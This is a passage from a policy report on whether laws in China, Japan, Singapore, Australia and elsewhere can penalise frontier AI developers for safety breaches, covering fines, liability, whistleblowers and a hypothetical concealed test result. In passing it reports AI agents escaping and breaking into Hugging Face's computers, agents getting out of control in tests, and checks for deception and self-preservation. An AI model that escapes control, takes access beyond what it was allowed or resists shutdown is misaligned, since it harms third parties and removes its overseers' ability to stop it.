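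These objections make a complete halt unlikely. The plaintiffs have a better chance of a narrower order, for example one requiring the companies to keep their agents off other people's computers, because it would rest on existing hacking laws and on incidents that have already happened. Even if they lose, the plaintiffs could uncover internal documents about how the companies assess their risks.

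### Is it safer to promise nothing?

A company can't break a safety promise it never made, so publishing a detailed safety framework gives regulators more statements to check. A developer can also weaken its framework before a release and then follow the new version fully. The companies that weakened their pledges to pause may have had other motives, such as competition, but consumer law gave them no reason to keep the old wording.

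The 2026 lawsuits also make candour risky. Florida is suing OpenAI for saying that its product is safe, while the nonprofits are suing five developers partly because their executives said that AI is dangerous, so a cautious lawyer might advise a chief executive to say neither. Developers that make safety promises jointly also risk claims under competition law. In September, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a plaintiff accused four developers of breaking that law and harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development.

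Companies still publish a lot about safety, mostly for commercial reasons. A bank or a hospital may refuse to buy a model without evidence of testing, so a developer that publishes nothing could lose more in sales than it gains from lower legal risk. Investors also want to know about the dangers, and securities law punishes companies that hide important ones. This helps explain why Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

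Saying nothing about safety is also an incomplete defence. The Rite Aid case shows that the FTC can call a practice unfair whatever the company promised, although the agency has not yet completed an unfairness case against a frontier developer. In some places, laws such as SB 53 also require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. These developers can still choose the wording, and a promise to test "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model.

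## Would a regulator discover the breach, and would the fine deter it?

A regulator would probably hear about a breach that the public can see, such as a false claim in an advertisement or a chatbot posting fake nudes. It would seldom hear about a skipped test or a near miss on a developer's own servers. Even if it did, most fines under older laws are too small to deter a leading developer, which can earn more than $200 million a day. The GDPR allows fines that are large enough, but it doesn't cover most of the nine safety duties.

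### What outsiders can see

Most of the cases so far began with something outsiders could see. A nonprofit collected Grok's images, a research outlet found 302.ai's open files, and Hugging Face noticed an intruder in its systems. Outsiders can't see test results, internal deployment or near misses in the same way. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about an incident, as when OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's announcement that its agents had escaped.

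Outside experts can't fill the gap on their own. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that independent evaluators can access developers' systems only if the developers agree, so evaluators have a strong incentive not to upset them. Former employees of the developers founded many of the leading evaluation groups, and some of these founders probably still own shares in the companies they test.

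Lawsuits uncover more, but they do so late. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. If that is true, a regulator with access to the test schedule could have found out in May 2024.

### Who can demand documents?

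Many older laws let officials demand evidence, and several don't require them to suspect a breach first.

| Law | What officials can demand | Must they suspect a breach? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection | Any information the regulator needs for its tasks, plus audits | No |
| Japanese data protection | Reports, documents and inspections needed to enforce the privacy law | No |
| US consumer protection | Special reports to the FTC on a company's business and practices | No |
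| Australian consumer protection | Documents, information and testimony about a possible breach | Yes |
| Singapore cybersecurity | Records and answers from anyone who can help investigate a cyber incident | No, but they need an incident or threat |
| Criminal law | Whatever a search warrant covers | Yes |

The US Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate without suspecting a breach, just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The agency's remit is a greater obstacle, since a developer could challenge a privacy regulator's demand for its pathogen tests as irrelevant to privacy.

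The FTC's power to order special reports is the most promising of these powers for frontier safety. In September 2025 the agency used it to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. It could ask similar questions about dangerous capabilities without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. But it would have to know what to ask for, and it couldn't get results from tests that a developer hadn't run.

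An inspector who works inside the company would discover a breach more easily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" among the principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants in AI legislation. American bank supervisors already station examiners inside the largest banks, but none of the laws in the table provides for officials to be stationed permanently at an AI developer.

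Heavier penalties can also make breaches harder to discover. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find could become evidence against them. This is a serious drawback because the companies that build frontier models have most of the expertise on them.

### Why foreign fines go unpaid

Courts in most countries won't collect another country's fines, so a regulator needs local assets to seize. Clearview AI, an American company that sells police forces searches of billions of faces scraped from the internet, has no such assets and has long resisted paying foreign fines.

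In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes that the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand, but sent that question back to the lower tribunal.

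Clearview then appealed on jurisdiction. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for October 19–21, 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, and whether work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside British privacy law. No judgment had been reported by early December. If the commissioner wins, the lower tribunal must still rule on the fine, and any fine it upholds must then be collected. URM Consulting's *ICO’s Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* calls fines on companies with no British assets "practically unenforceable".

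Italy's experience is worse, because Clearview appears to have ignored a deletion order as well as a fine. Italy fined the company €20 million in 2022. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that in April 2025 the fine was unpaid and Italians' data was still on Clearview's servers. But orders can worry the company more than fines do. In the British appeal, Clearview argued that having to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

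Most frontier developers are easier to penalise than Clearview. They sell to the public in Britain and Europe, so privacy law plainly covers them, and the largest have offices there. The Clearview case is a better guide to enforcement against a developer like DeepSeek, which told Italy's regulator that it didn't operate in Italy.

Local assets don't guarantee quick payment either. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies with large Irish subsidiaries. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million. An Irish court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable. Unlike Clearview, these companies will probably have to pay if they lose in court.

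### Blocking a service instead

A government can block a service or get its app removed even if it can't reach the company's money, because it can give orders to internet providers, or to Apple and Google, which have a lot to lose in its territory. When governments in Southeast Asia blocked Grok, the company made promises within weeks, while Clearview has resisted the British fine for more than four years.

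In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's platform law, after DeepSeek failed to comply with a request about transfers of data to China. The commissioner couldn't order the app's removal, so Apple and Google had to decide whether to remove it.

Blocking a service doesn't affect a model that the developer uses only internally, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also hurts the businesses and public bodies that rely on the service, so companies might not believe a threat to block it from a government that plans to use their models itself, as Japan's does.

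### Would the fine be worth paying?

A company that thinks only about money would compare what it gains from a breach with the penalty it expects:

Expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance of a sanction once discovered × amount of the sanction

Suppose a developer could release a model six weeks earlier by ignoring a safety duty. Six weeks is a realistic figure, because Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least that long to improve security and alignment, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced. Anthropic's published revenue allows a rough estimate of what such a delay costs:

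1. Daily revenue: EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, of $81 billion. Divided by 365, that is about $222 million a day. The average for the third quarter was lower, at about $183 million, based on the $16.8 billion reported in Dina (2026), *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*.
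2. Growth: the run rate rose by $10 billion in October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). Six weeks of growth at that pace would add about $13.5 billion.
3. Cost of the delay: assume that growth stops for six weeks and that the company then catches up immediately. On average its run rate would be $6.75 billion too low during those weeks. Multiplied by 42/365, that is about $780 million in lost revenue.
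4. Chance of paying: assume a 20% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of a sanction after that, or 10% overall. These are guesses, and probably generous ones for a breach that only insiders can see.

The table applies that 10% to the maximum fines under three older laws. For the GDPR, it assumes the company's turnover in the relevant year was $81 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Expected penalty |
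| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | 10 minutes | $150,000 |
| Australian Consumer Law, fixed maximum | A$50 million ($33 million) | 3.6 hours | $3.3 million |
| GDPR | 4% of turnover ($3.24 billion) | 14.6 days | $324 million |

All the expected penalties are far below $780 million. The Chinese and Australian fines would be too small even if the company were certain to pay them. The GDPR fine would deter the breach if the overall chance of paying it were above 24%, but it applies only to breaches of privacy law.

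The $780 million estimate is crude. It is too high because it counts revenue instead of profit and assumes that all growth depends on the new model. But it could be far too low if the company stayed six weeks behind instead of catching up, because the company would lose about another $1.1 billion every month.

Australia's alternative maximum is three times the benefit of the breach. It would deter a purely profit-driven company only if the chance of paying were above one in three. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty is 30% of the gain. Australia could also fine the company for several breaches, which would raise the total.

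Delay weakens fines further. In September 2026 the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026). That is less than half a day's revenue for Google's parent company. The complaints behind the case date from as early as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine due in eight years costs it less than half as much as the same fine paid today.

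Blocking is a stronger deterrent than the fine in this calculation. If Australia provided 2% of Anthropic's revenue, a ban there would cost the company about $4.4 million a day, and the loss would exceed the fixed A$50 million maximum fine in just over a week.

### Shavell's case for acting before harm

Older laws often leave severe risks to liability, under which a company pays only after it has hurt someone. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a journal in 1984) is the classic account of when liability works worse than safety rules set in advance. It compares the two on four points: whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

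A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the lowest value of:

x + p(x) × h

A company that has assets y, and faces a lawsuit with probability q after an accident, instead minimises:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

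If q is 1 and the company can pay for all the harm it causes, the two expressions match and liability alone works perfectly. Otherwise the company takes too little care. Regulation also falls short in the model, because the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is and so sets one standard that is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell concludes that using both liability and regulation is usually best, unless lawsuits are so unlikely or assets so small that liability adds nothing to regulation.

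### Harm that no developer could pay for

An example from Ramakrishnan shows how much limited assets matter. A developer worth $5 billion can choose among three levels of safety, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns apply Shavell's formulas, assuming victims always sue.

| Level of safety | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
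| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society is best off with comprehensive safety, but basic safety is cheapest for the developer, because it can't lose more than $5 billion.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can improve the incentive, since a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. On these numbers, the developer would choose advanced safety if courts accepted it as reasonable, paying $50 million instead of $60 million. But it would go back to basic safety if courts insisted on comprehensive safety.

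Leading developers are now worth far more than $5 billion, but they also owe more. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for its remaining assets. A company facing ruin may also take bigger risks. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer expecting a crippling judgment might race even faster towards superhuman AI, since it would have little left to lose.

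The most ambitious proposal, from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), is to make developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected damage from that risk was $2 billion. Courts could therefore award each victim an extra $20 million in punitive damages, but they would have to relax their rules, which normally require malice or recklessness. Weil accepts that the idea also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

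Compulsory insurance would make developers pay earlier. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, risk-based premiums spread the expected loss over time, and studies of environmental damage suggest that insurance mandates can improve outcomes. An insurance mandate would need new legislation, as would a proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't cover, which would give each a reason to watch the others.

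### Would anyone sue, and who knows the risk?

In Shavell's model, lawsuits fail when harm is widely spread or hard to trace, as some AI harms are. Investigators might never learn which model helped a terrorist, especially if the terrorist ran a downloaded copy offline. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than the harms of climate change, which is plausible for a chatbot that keeps logs. Even if investigators traced the harm to a model, the developer could blame the user's choice.

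The best argument for liability is that frontier developers clearly know more about their models than any government does. Shavell favours liability when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. Weil adds that liability rewards developers for inventing new safety measures, while a regulator can mostly only require measures that already exist.

But developers still understand the worst risks poorly, and governments may know more about who is trying to build biological weapons. A rule that requires developers to investigate would produce knowledge that liability can discourage them from seeking. In 2024, Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but now argues that rules set in advance are urgently needed because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

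Rules would also cost less to administer than liability. Regulators would have to supervise only a handful of frontier developers, while a liability system for catastrophes would have to deal with an enormous number of victims.

### Reputation and personal liability

Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the financial loss. If a developer lied about its tests, a bank might drop it and talented researchers might leave.

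The risk to its reputation deters a company most when the people it might hurt are the ones it does business with. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that American companies caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain, with little sign of a further loss from reputation. The victims were mostly not the companies' customers, and the same would be true of many victims of a pathogen or a cyberattack. Customers also can't punish a breach that nobody has discovered.

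Personal liability could deter managers more than a company fine does, because they can't treat a prison sentence or a ban from senior posts as a business expense. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors pay personally after a catastrophe if their company had not hired competent independent evaluators. Managers could not afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic, but the risk of losing their homes would give them a reason to insist on hiring evaluators.

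Regulators are already considering personal liability for the directors of companies they can't reach. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Executives who travel to Europe may take such a case more seriously than another unpaid fine. For most safety duties, though, a prosecutor would still need an existing offence to charge them with.

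## Which safety duties are left without a usable penalty?

Older laws in China, Japan, Singapore and Australia leave most of a frontier developer's safety duties without a usable penalty unless someone has been hurt or misled. The main exceptions are security duties in China and the duty not to retaliate against whistleblowers in Japan and Australia.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

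The broadest evidence comes from an August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues, which covers twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, Singapore, Australia and the EU. It leaves out China and the United States because they host frontier developers. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidelines and strategies for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts and recorded when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

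The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of these (22%) were in binding law, and more than half of those came from the EU and Brazil. Japan had 25 provisions, none of them binding. Australia had 45, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but its binding ones were all in sector-specific laws.

Very few of the binding provisions apply to the companies that build models. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires a model provider to report a serious incident. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

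The study also explains that borrowed reporting systems miss AI incidents because they keep their original triggers, such as data leaks, service outages or suspicious payments. If a model fails dangerously without causing one of these events, nobody may have to report it. Governments can fix this by adding AI-related triggers to existing systems. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told financial firms to file a report when they suspect that someone is using generative AI or deepfakes, and India added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

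This is a working paper, and an AI model helped extract most of the provisions, although a researcher checked each one. It examines what the texts require, not what companies do. An expert interviewed about Japan said that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", which a count of binding laws can't capture.

The study also leaves out most older laws, which is a bigger limitation for the question here. It counted a general statute only if it named a harm specific to this kind of AI, such as deepfakes, and expressly covered AI-generated material or conduct. Ordinary privacy, cybersecurity and consumer laws mostly don't meet those conditions, even though regulators have used them against AI companies. The 22% figure therefore reflects how rarely governments have written binding rules for general-purpose AI, not how rarely they could punish a developer.

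The paper also contradicts itself about South Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its main text says that Article 30 of Korea's AI act does. The main text probably cites the wrong article. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's English version of the act (2026), Article 30 covers "support for verification and certification", while Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety". Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* also places the safety measures for high-performance AI in Article 32, and the law firm Cooley (2026) says that these extra duties apply above a computing threshold.

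Korea therefore has a binding safety duty for developers of the largest models. The abstract is right only if that duty doesn't require developers to evaluate those models. The separate finding about evaluation bodies looks sound, because *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, urges Korea to authorise its safety institute to evaluate models already in use.

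### Nine duties in four countries

The table applies the five-part test to an ordinary frontier developer, meaning one that no government has designated as critical infrastructure. "Now" means officials could penalise the company as soon as it neglected the duty. "Only if misled" means the company must also have deceived its customers. The entries are judgments about how the laws would apply, since courts have decided almost none of these questions.

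| Safety duty | China | Japan | Singapore | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Test for dangerous capabilities | Only if misled | Only if misled | Only if misled | Only if misled |
| 2. Publish and follow a safety framework | Only if misled | Only if misled | Only if misled | Only if misled |
| 3. Secure model weights | Now | Not punishable | Not punishable | Not punishable |
| 4. Report serious incidents and near misses | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |
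| 5. Admit outside evaluators | Now, for officials | Only if misled | Only if misled | Only if misled |
| 6. Supervise internal deployment | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |
| 7. Keep the ability to stop a model | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |
| 8. Halt at a set risk level | Not punishable | Not punishable | Not punishable | Only if misled |
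| 9. Protect staff who raise concerns | Not punishable | Now, for some reports | Not punishable | Now |

Only four of the 36 entries say "now", and all four have important limits.

### Tests and safety frameworks

None of the four countries has an older law that requires a developer to test whether its model can help make a weapon. In China, the year's tougher enforcement has come from rules on labelling AI content and new rules for particular sectors, according to *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026). Chinese authorities have also started building a safety benchmark for AI models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as addressing problems such as data leaks and false answers.

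A developer that falsely claims to have run the test is easier to punish, although the penalties vary widely between countries. In Australia, the maximum is at least A$50 million. Japan can charge a company 3% of its sales of the product it misdescribed. China's law on unfair competition allows fines of up to 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for false publicity. Singapore's consumer regulator can't fine a company for a false claim. It has to ask a court to order the company to stop, so the company risks punishment only if it disobeys the order.

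Australia might soon be able to act even where no one has made a false claim, if instructions for a weapon count as harmful material under its new Digital Duty of Care Act. The Australian entry for the first duty would then change to "now", but only for models the public can use.

Only one of the second duty's two parts is enforceable. None of the four countries makes a developer publish a safety framework, but a regulator can punish a company that falsely tells customers it followed one. Australia is again the strictest, because companies there must be able to justify promises about the future.

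### Model weights and incident reports

China can punish a developer for leaving its weights unprotected, just as it fined the Henan hospital for poor security although no theft was reported. But the maximum fine for basic security failures starts at only 50,000 yuan (about $7,400).

Cybersecurity law in the other three countries mostly doesn't cover AI developers. Japan's new reporting duty for infrastructure operators took effect on October 1, 2026, according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future. The company expects the operators' suppliers to receive requests to fix weaknesses. An AI developer could get a request about a product that a power company uses, but is unlikely to get one about the servers that hold its unreleased models.

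The best argument against the "not punishable" verdict for these three countries is that data protection law might cover model weights if someone could extract personal data from them.

Data protection law also provides most of the enforceable duties to report incidents. All four countries require companies to report certain leaks of personal data, and China also requires them to report serious network incidents. A developer that hid such a leak or incident could face a penalty. But if a criminal used the developer's model to attack somebody else, these laws would not require the developer to report it.

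The gap is wider for near misses, because by definition they do no damage. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report them in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Such a duty wouldn't be hard to write. Guidelines from South Korea's financial regulator ask firms to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "may occur", but the guidelines are voluntary and apply only to finance.

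### Outside evaluators

In China, the government acts as the outside evaluator because it can require companies to explain the models behind their public services. This power doesn't give independent scientists a right to test models, and it doesn't cover models that companies don't offer to the public.

Japan, Singapore and Australia have government institutes that test AI models, but developers can refuse to give them unreleased models. Self-assessment is the norm elsewhere too. Of the 136 evaluation provisions in the mapping study, 90 let organisations assess themselves and only 30 mention an independent third party. A company could still be penalised for advertising an independent test that never happened.

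Governments have more influence as customers. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires testing before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. A company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner comes closest to compelling an evaluation, because AI companion providers have to answer its questions about their safeguards. But the Commissioner can ask only about online safety, and it gets the company's own account of the product.

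### Internal deployment and the off switch

A developer is unlikely to be guilty of hacking if its agents break into someone else's computers without its knowledge, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, even if it didn't supervise them or couldn't stop them.

The law is stricter about deaths. All four countries can prosecute people who cause a death through sufficiently serious negligence, even if they did not know it was happening. The developer would also lose one of its best defences, that a user had freely chosen to do harm, because the agent would have been the company's own.

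Such cases are difficult even after a disaster. In 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives of TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. The courts found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami as large as the one in 2011. An AI executive would find this argument harder to make now that agents from several developers have got out of control in tests. But prosecutors would still have to wait until somebody had died or, in some countries, been injured.

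Workplace safety law might allow earlier action. An Australian business must protect the public as well as its own workers from risks created by its work, as far as is reasonably practicable, and a regulator can prosecute before anyone is injured. Singapore imposes a similar duty. If a developer ran a dangerous agent from an office in Sydney, the regulator could argue that poor supervision had put the public at risk. The case would be novel, and the regulator would first need to find out about the agent. The large developers also do most of their work in other countries.

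A mandatory assessment framework requires public agencies in New South Wales to consider whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. A developer that couldn't answer these questions might lose a sale. But only four of the 136 evaluation provisions involve tests of whether people can control a system, and three of those come from New South Wales.

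Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), but so far they have given developers only guidance on it.

### Stopping at a danger line

No older law in the four countries sets a level of capability at which a developer has to stop. New AI rules elsewhere haven't done so either, since none of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping study specifies a capability threshold. The only threshold is usually one the company set for itself and can change.

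Australia might have a case, under its rule on unsupported promises, against a developer that told customers it would pause but never had a realistic plan to do so. In the other three countries, a regulator would probably have to show that the company was lying when it made the promise. A company that changed its mind under pressure from competitors would have a good defence.

Governments can order a halt themselves, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023, but they need a legal basis for it. The danger threshold a company sets for itself does not provide that basis.

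### Can an employee safely report a problem?

Protecting staff matters for all the other duties, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. Whistlelink, which sells whistleblowing software, cites a 2018 report from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency in which whistleblowers accounted for nearly 60% of the sources that exposed corporate wrongdoing, and internal audits for 37.6%.

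Japan greatly strengthened its whistleblower law on December 1, 2026. The details are in 日本時事新聞's *改正公益通報者保護法、12月1日施行 通報理由の解雇に刑事罰、法人は罰金3000万円以下* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site:

- A manager who fires or disciplines an employee for a protected report can go to prison for up to six months or pay a fine of up to ¥300,000 (about $1,900).
- The company can be fined up to ¥30 million (about $190,000).
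- If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, courts in civil cases presume that it was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise.
- Companies can't make staff agree not to report or, without good reason, try to identify who did.

The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that a retaliatory dismissal is invalid and that freelancers now get protection too.

Japan's whistleblower law protects people only when they report conduct that carries a criminal penalty or an administrative fine under one of about 510 listed laws. Leaking customers' data can qualify, but skipping a test for biological weapons risk doesn't, because no Japanese law punishes it. The AI Promotion Act has no penalties, so breaking it can't qualify either. Engineers therefore have the least protection when they report dangers that older laws don't cover.

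Japanese whistleblowers also risk being sued. News On Japan's *Whistleblowers Face Multimillion-Yen Lawsuits* describes damages claims of more than ¥20 million, some approaching ¥50 million (about $314,000). The new criminal penalties apply to dismissal and discipline, so they don't directly deter a company from suing.

Australia's Corporations Act is better suited to AI safety. It protects company employees who report a "danger to the public", even if nobody has broken a particular law. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered TerraCom, a coal company, to pay A$7.5 million (about US$5 million) for its treatment of a whistleblower. The corporate regulator has also taken an interest in prevention and has reported on whistleblowing practices at 134 companies, according to JD Supra's *Whistleblower laws*.

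Singapore has no general whistleblower law. Wrongly dismissed employees can claim compensation, but that is not a penalty for silencing a safety warning. China has only sector-specific rules, according to Whistlelink. *Whistleblowing Legislation in Asia and Oceania*, by the reporting-hotline company Safecall, says that enforcement in China can be inconsistent. None of these four countries' laws would give much help to employees in San Francisco, where several leading developers are based.

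### A concealed test result

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives people serious help in making a biological weapon. The company tells nobody, and its engineers keep using the model to write code and run experiments. Suppose also that the company has staff and servers in each country, so that each has the best chance of acting.

The company has made no public claim about the model, so consumer law doesn't apply. No personal data has leaked. Nobody has used the model to hurt anyone, and the company doesn't want anybody to.

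In China, the main rules on generative AI don't apply to a model that a company hasn't offered to the public. The Cybersecurity Law requires the company to protect its servers, but it may already be doing that well. Officials might try the Data Security Law, which requires companies that handle "important data" to assess the risks regularly and send reports to the authorities. If the model's test results counted as important data, the company would have to guard them and report on how it handled them, but it could still keep using the model.

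If the CAC heard about the result, it could more simply summon the managers and tell them to deal with the danger, and a Chinese company would be foolish to refuse. But the company has no clear duty to tell the CAC, and an employee who reported it would be taking a risk.

Japanese officials could ask the company whether it had any dangerous models, and it could decline to answer. The new whistleblower penalties would probably not protect an engineer who reported the result to a ministry, because hiding it breaks none of the listed laws.

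Japan may soon add penalties to its AI law. A government panel outlined a bill to do so on November 27, 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). An outline from earlier that month covered powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with biological and similar weapons. 日本時事新聞 reports that providers would have to take safety measures and report to the government, and could be punished for failing to report or disobeying an order. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $628,000) and the maximum prison term at one year.

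Under that bill, concealing the result might be an offence in itself, if the duties cover models that nobody outside the company can use. 日本時事新聞 describes them as duties on companies that provide AI, while Kyodo refers to companies that develop and operate it. The company in this example develops and operates the model but doesn't provide it to anyone, so the final wording could decide whether the duties apply to it.

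In Singapore, police can order online services to adopt safeguards against scams and hacking, but this model isn't an online service and the danger is biological. The closest thing to a reporting duty is in the Criminal Procedure Code, which requires people to tell the police about certain serious crimes that they know someone has committed or intends to commit. The company might have to report a real plot it found in its logs, but a test result shows only that the model could help with one.

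Australia's new duty of care doesn't cover a model that the public can't use, and its AI Safety Institute can't demand the result. The government might have more success with its controls on defence technology. Giving certain weapons-related technology to some foreign citizens without a permit is a crime, even inside Australia. If the model's answers contained controlled technology, the company could break the law by letting some foreign employees use it without a permit. Like the American export directive against Anthropic, these controls would limit who could use the model without making it safer.

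The result is most likely to become known in Australia, because an engineer there could lawfully report a public danger. The engineer could report it to the corporate regulator, although that regulator has no power over AI safety. If that report achieved nothing, the engineer could, in an emergency, go to a journalist or a member of parliament. Australian law could punish the company for retaliating against the engineer, but not for hiding the result.

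The company would be in more trouble if it lied. If the AI Safety Institute asked about the model and a manager replied that the tests had found nothing, knowing this was false, that could be a crime, because Australian law punishes people who knowingly give false information to a federal government body. The manager could avoid this by refusing to answer.

An attack would change the case in all four countries. If a thief copied the weights and used the model to make a pathogen that killed people, the concealed result would be strong evidence that the company had known of the danger, something prosecutors couldn't prove about TEPCO's executives. It would also help victims seeking compensation in China, where a September opinion from the Supreme People's Court requires them to show that the provider of a generative AI service was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly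 Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The company would answer that it had kept the model private and that the thief had chosen to kill. A court might accept that, even though the company had known for months what a thief could do with the model.

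## Do AI laws with their own penalties close the gap?

AI laws with their own penalties only partly close the gap. They can punish a frontier developer for skipping a safety step even if no one has been hurt, which older laws rarely do. But some of them have fines too small to matter, and California's largely lets developers write the rules they must follow. As of December 5, 2026, no authority appears to have fined a frontier developer for a safety breach under any of these laws.

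The laws worth examining come from the EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. China's draft AI laws and Australia's abandoned guardrails never took effect, so they have no enforcement record.

### Coverage and fines

The EU fine in the table comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the AI Act's rules on fines for general-purpose models. The Californian details come from AGORA's copy of SB 53.

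| Law | Companies with safety duties | Enforcer | Start | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Attorney general | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
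| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Attorney general | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea's AI act | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

New York will require safety frameworks, and will require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included an audit duty starting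 in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law has none.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with less revenue would face no fine under SB 53 for hiding an incident, even if its model were dangerous.

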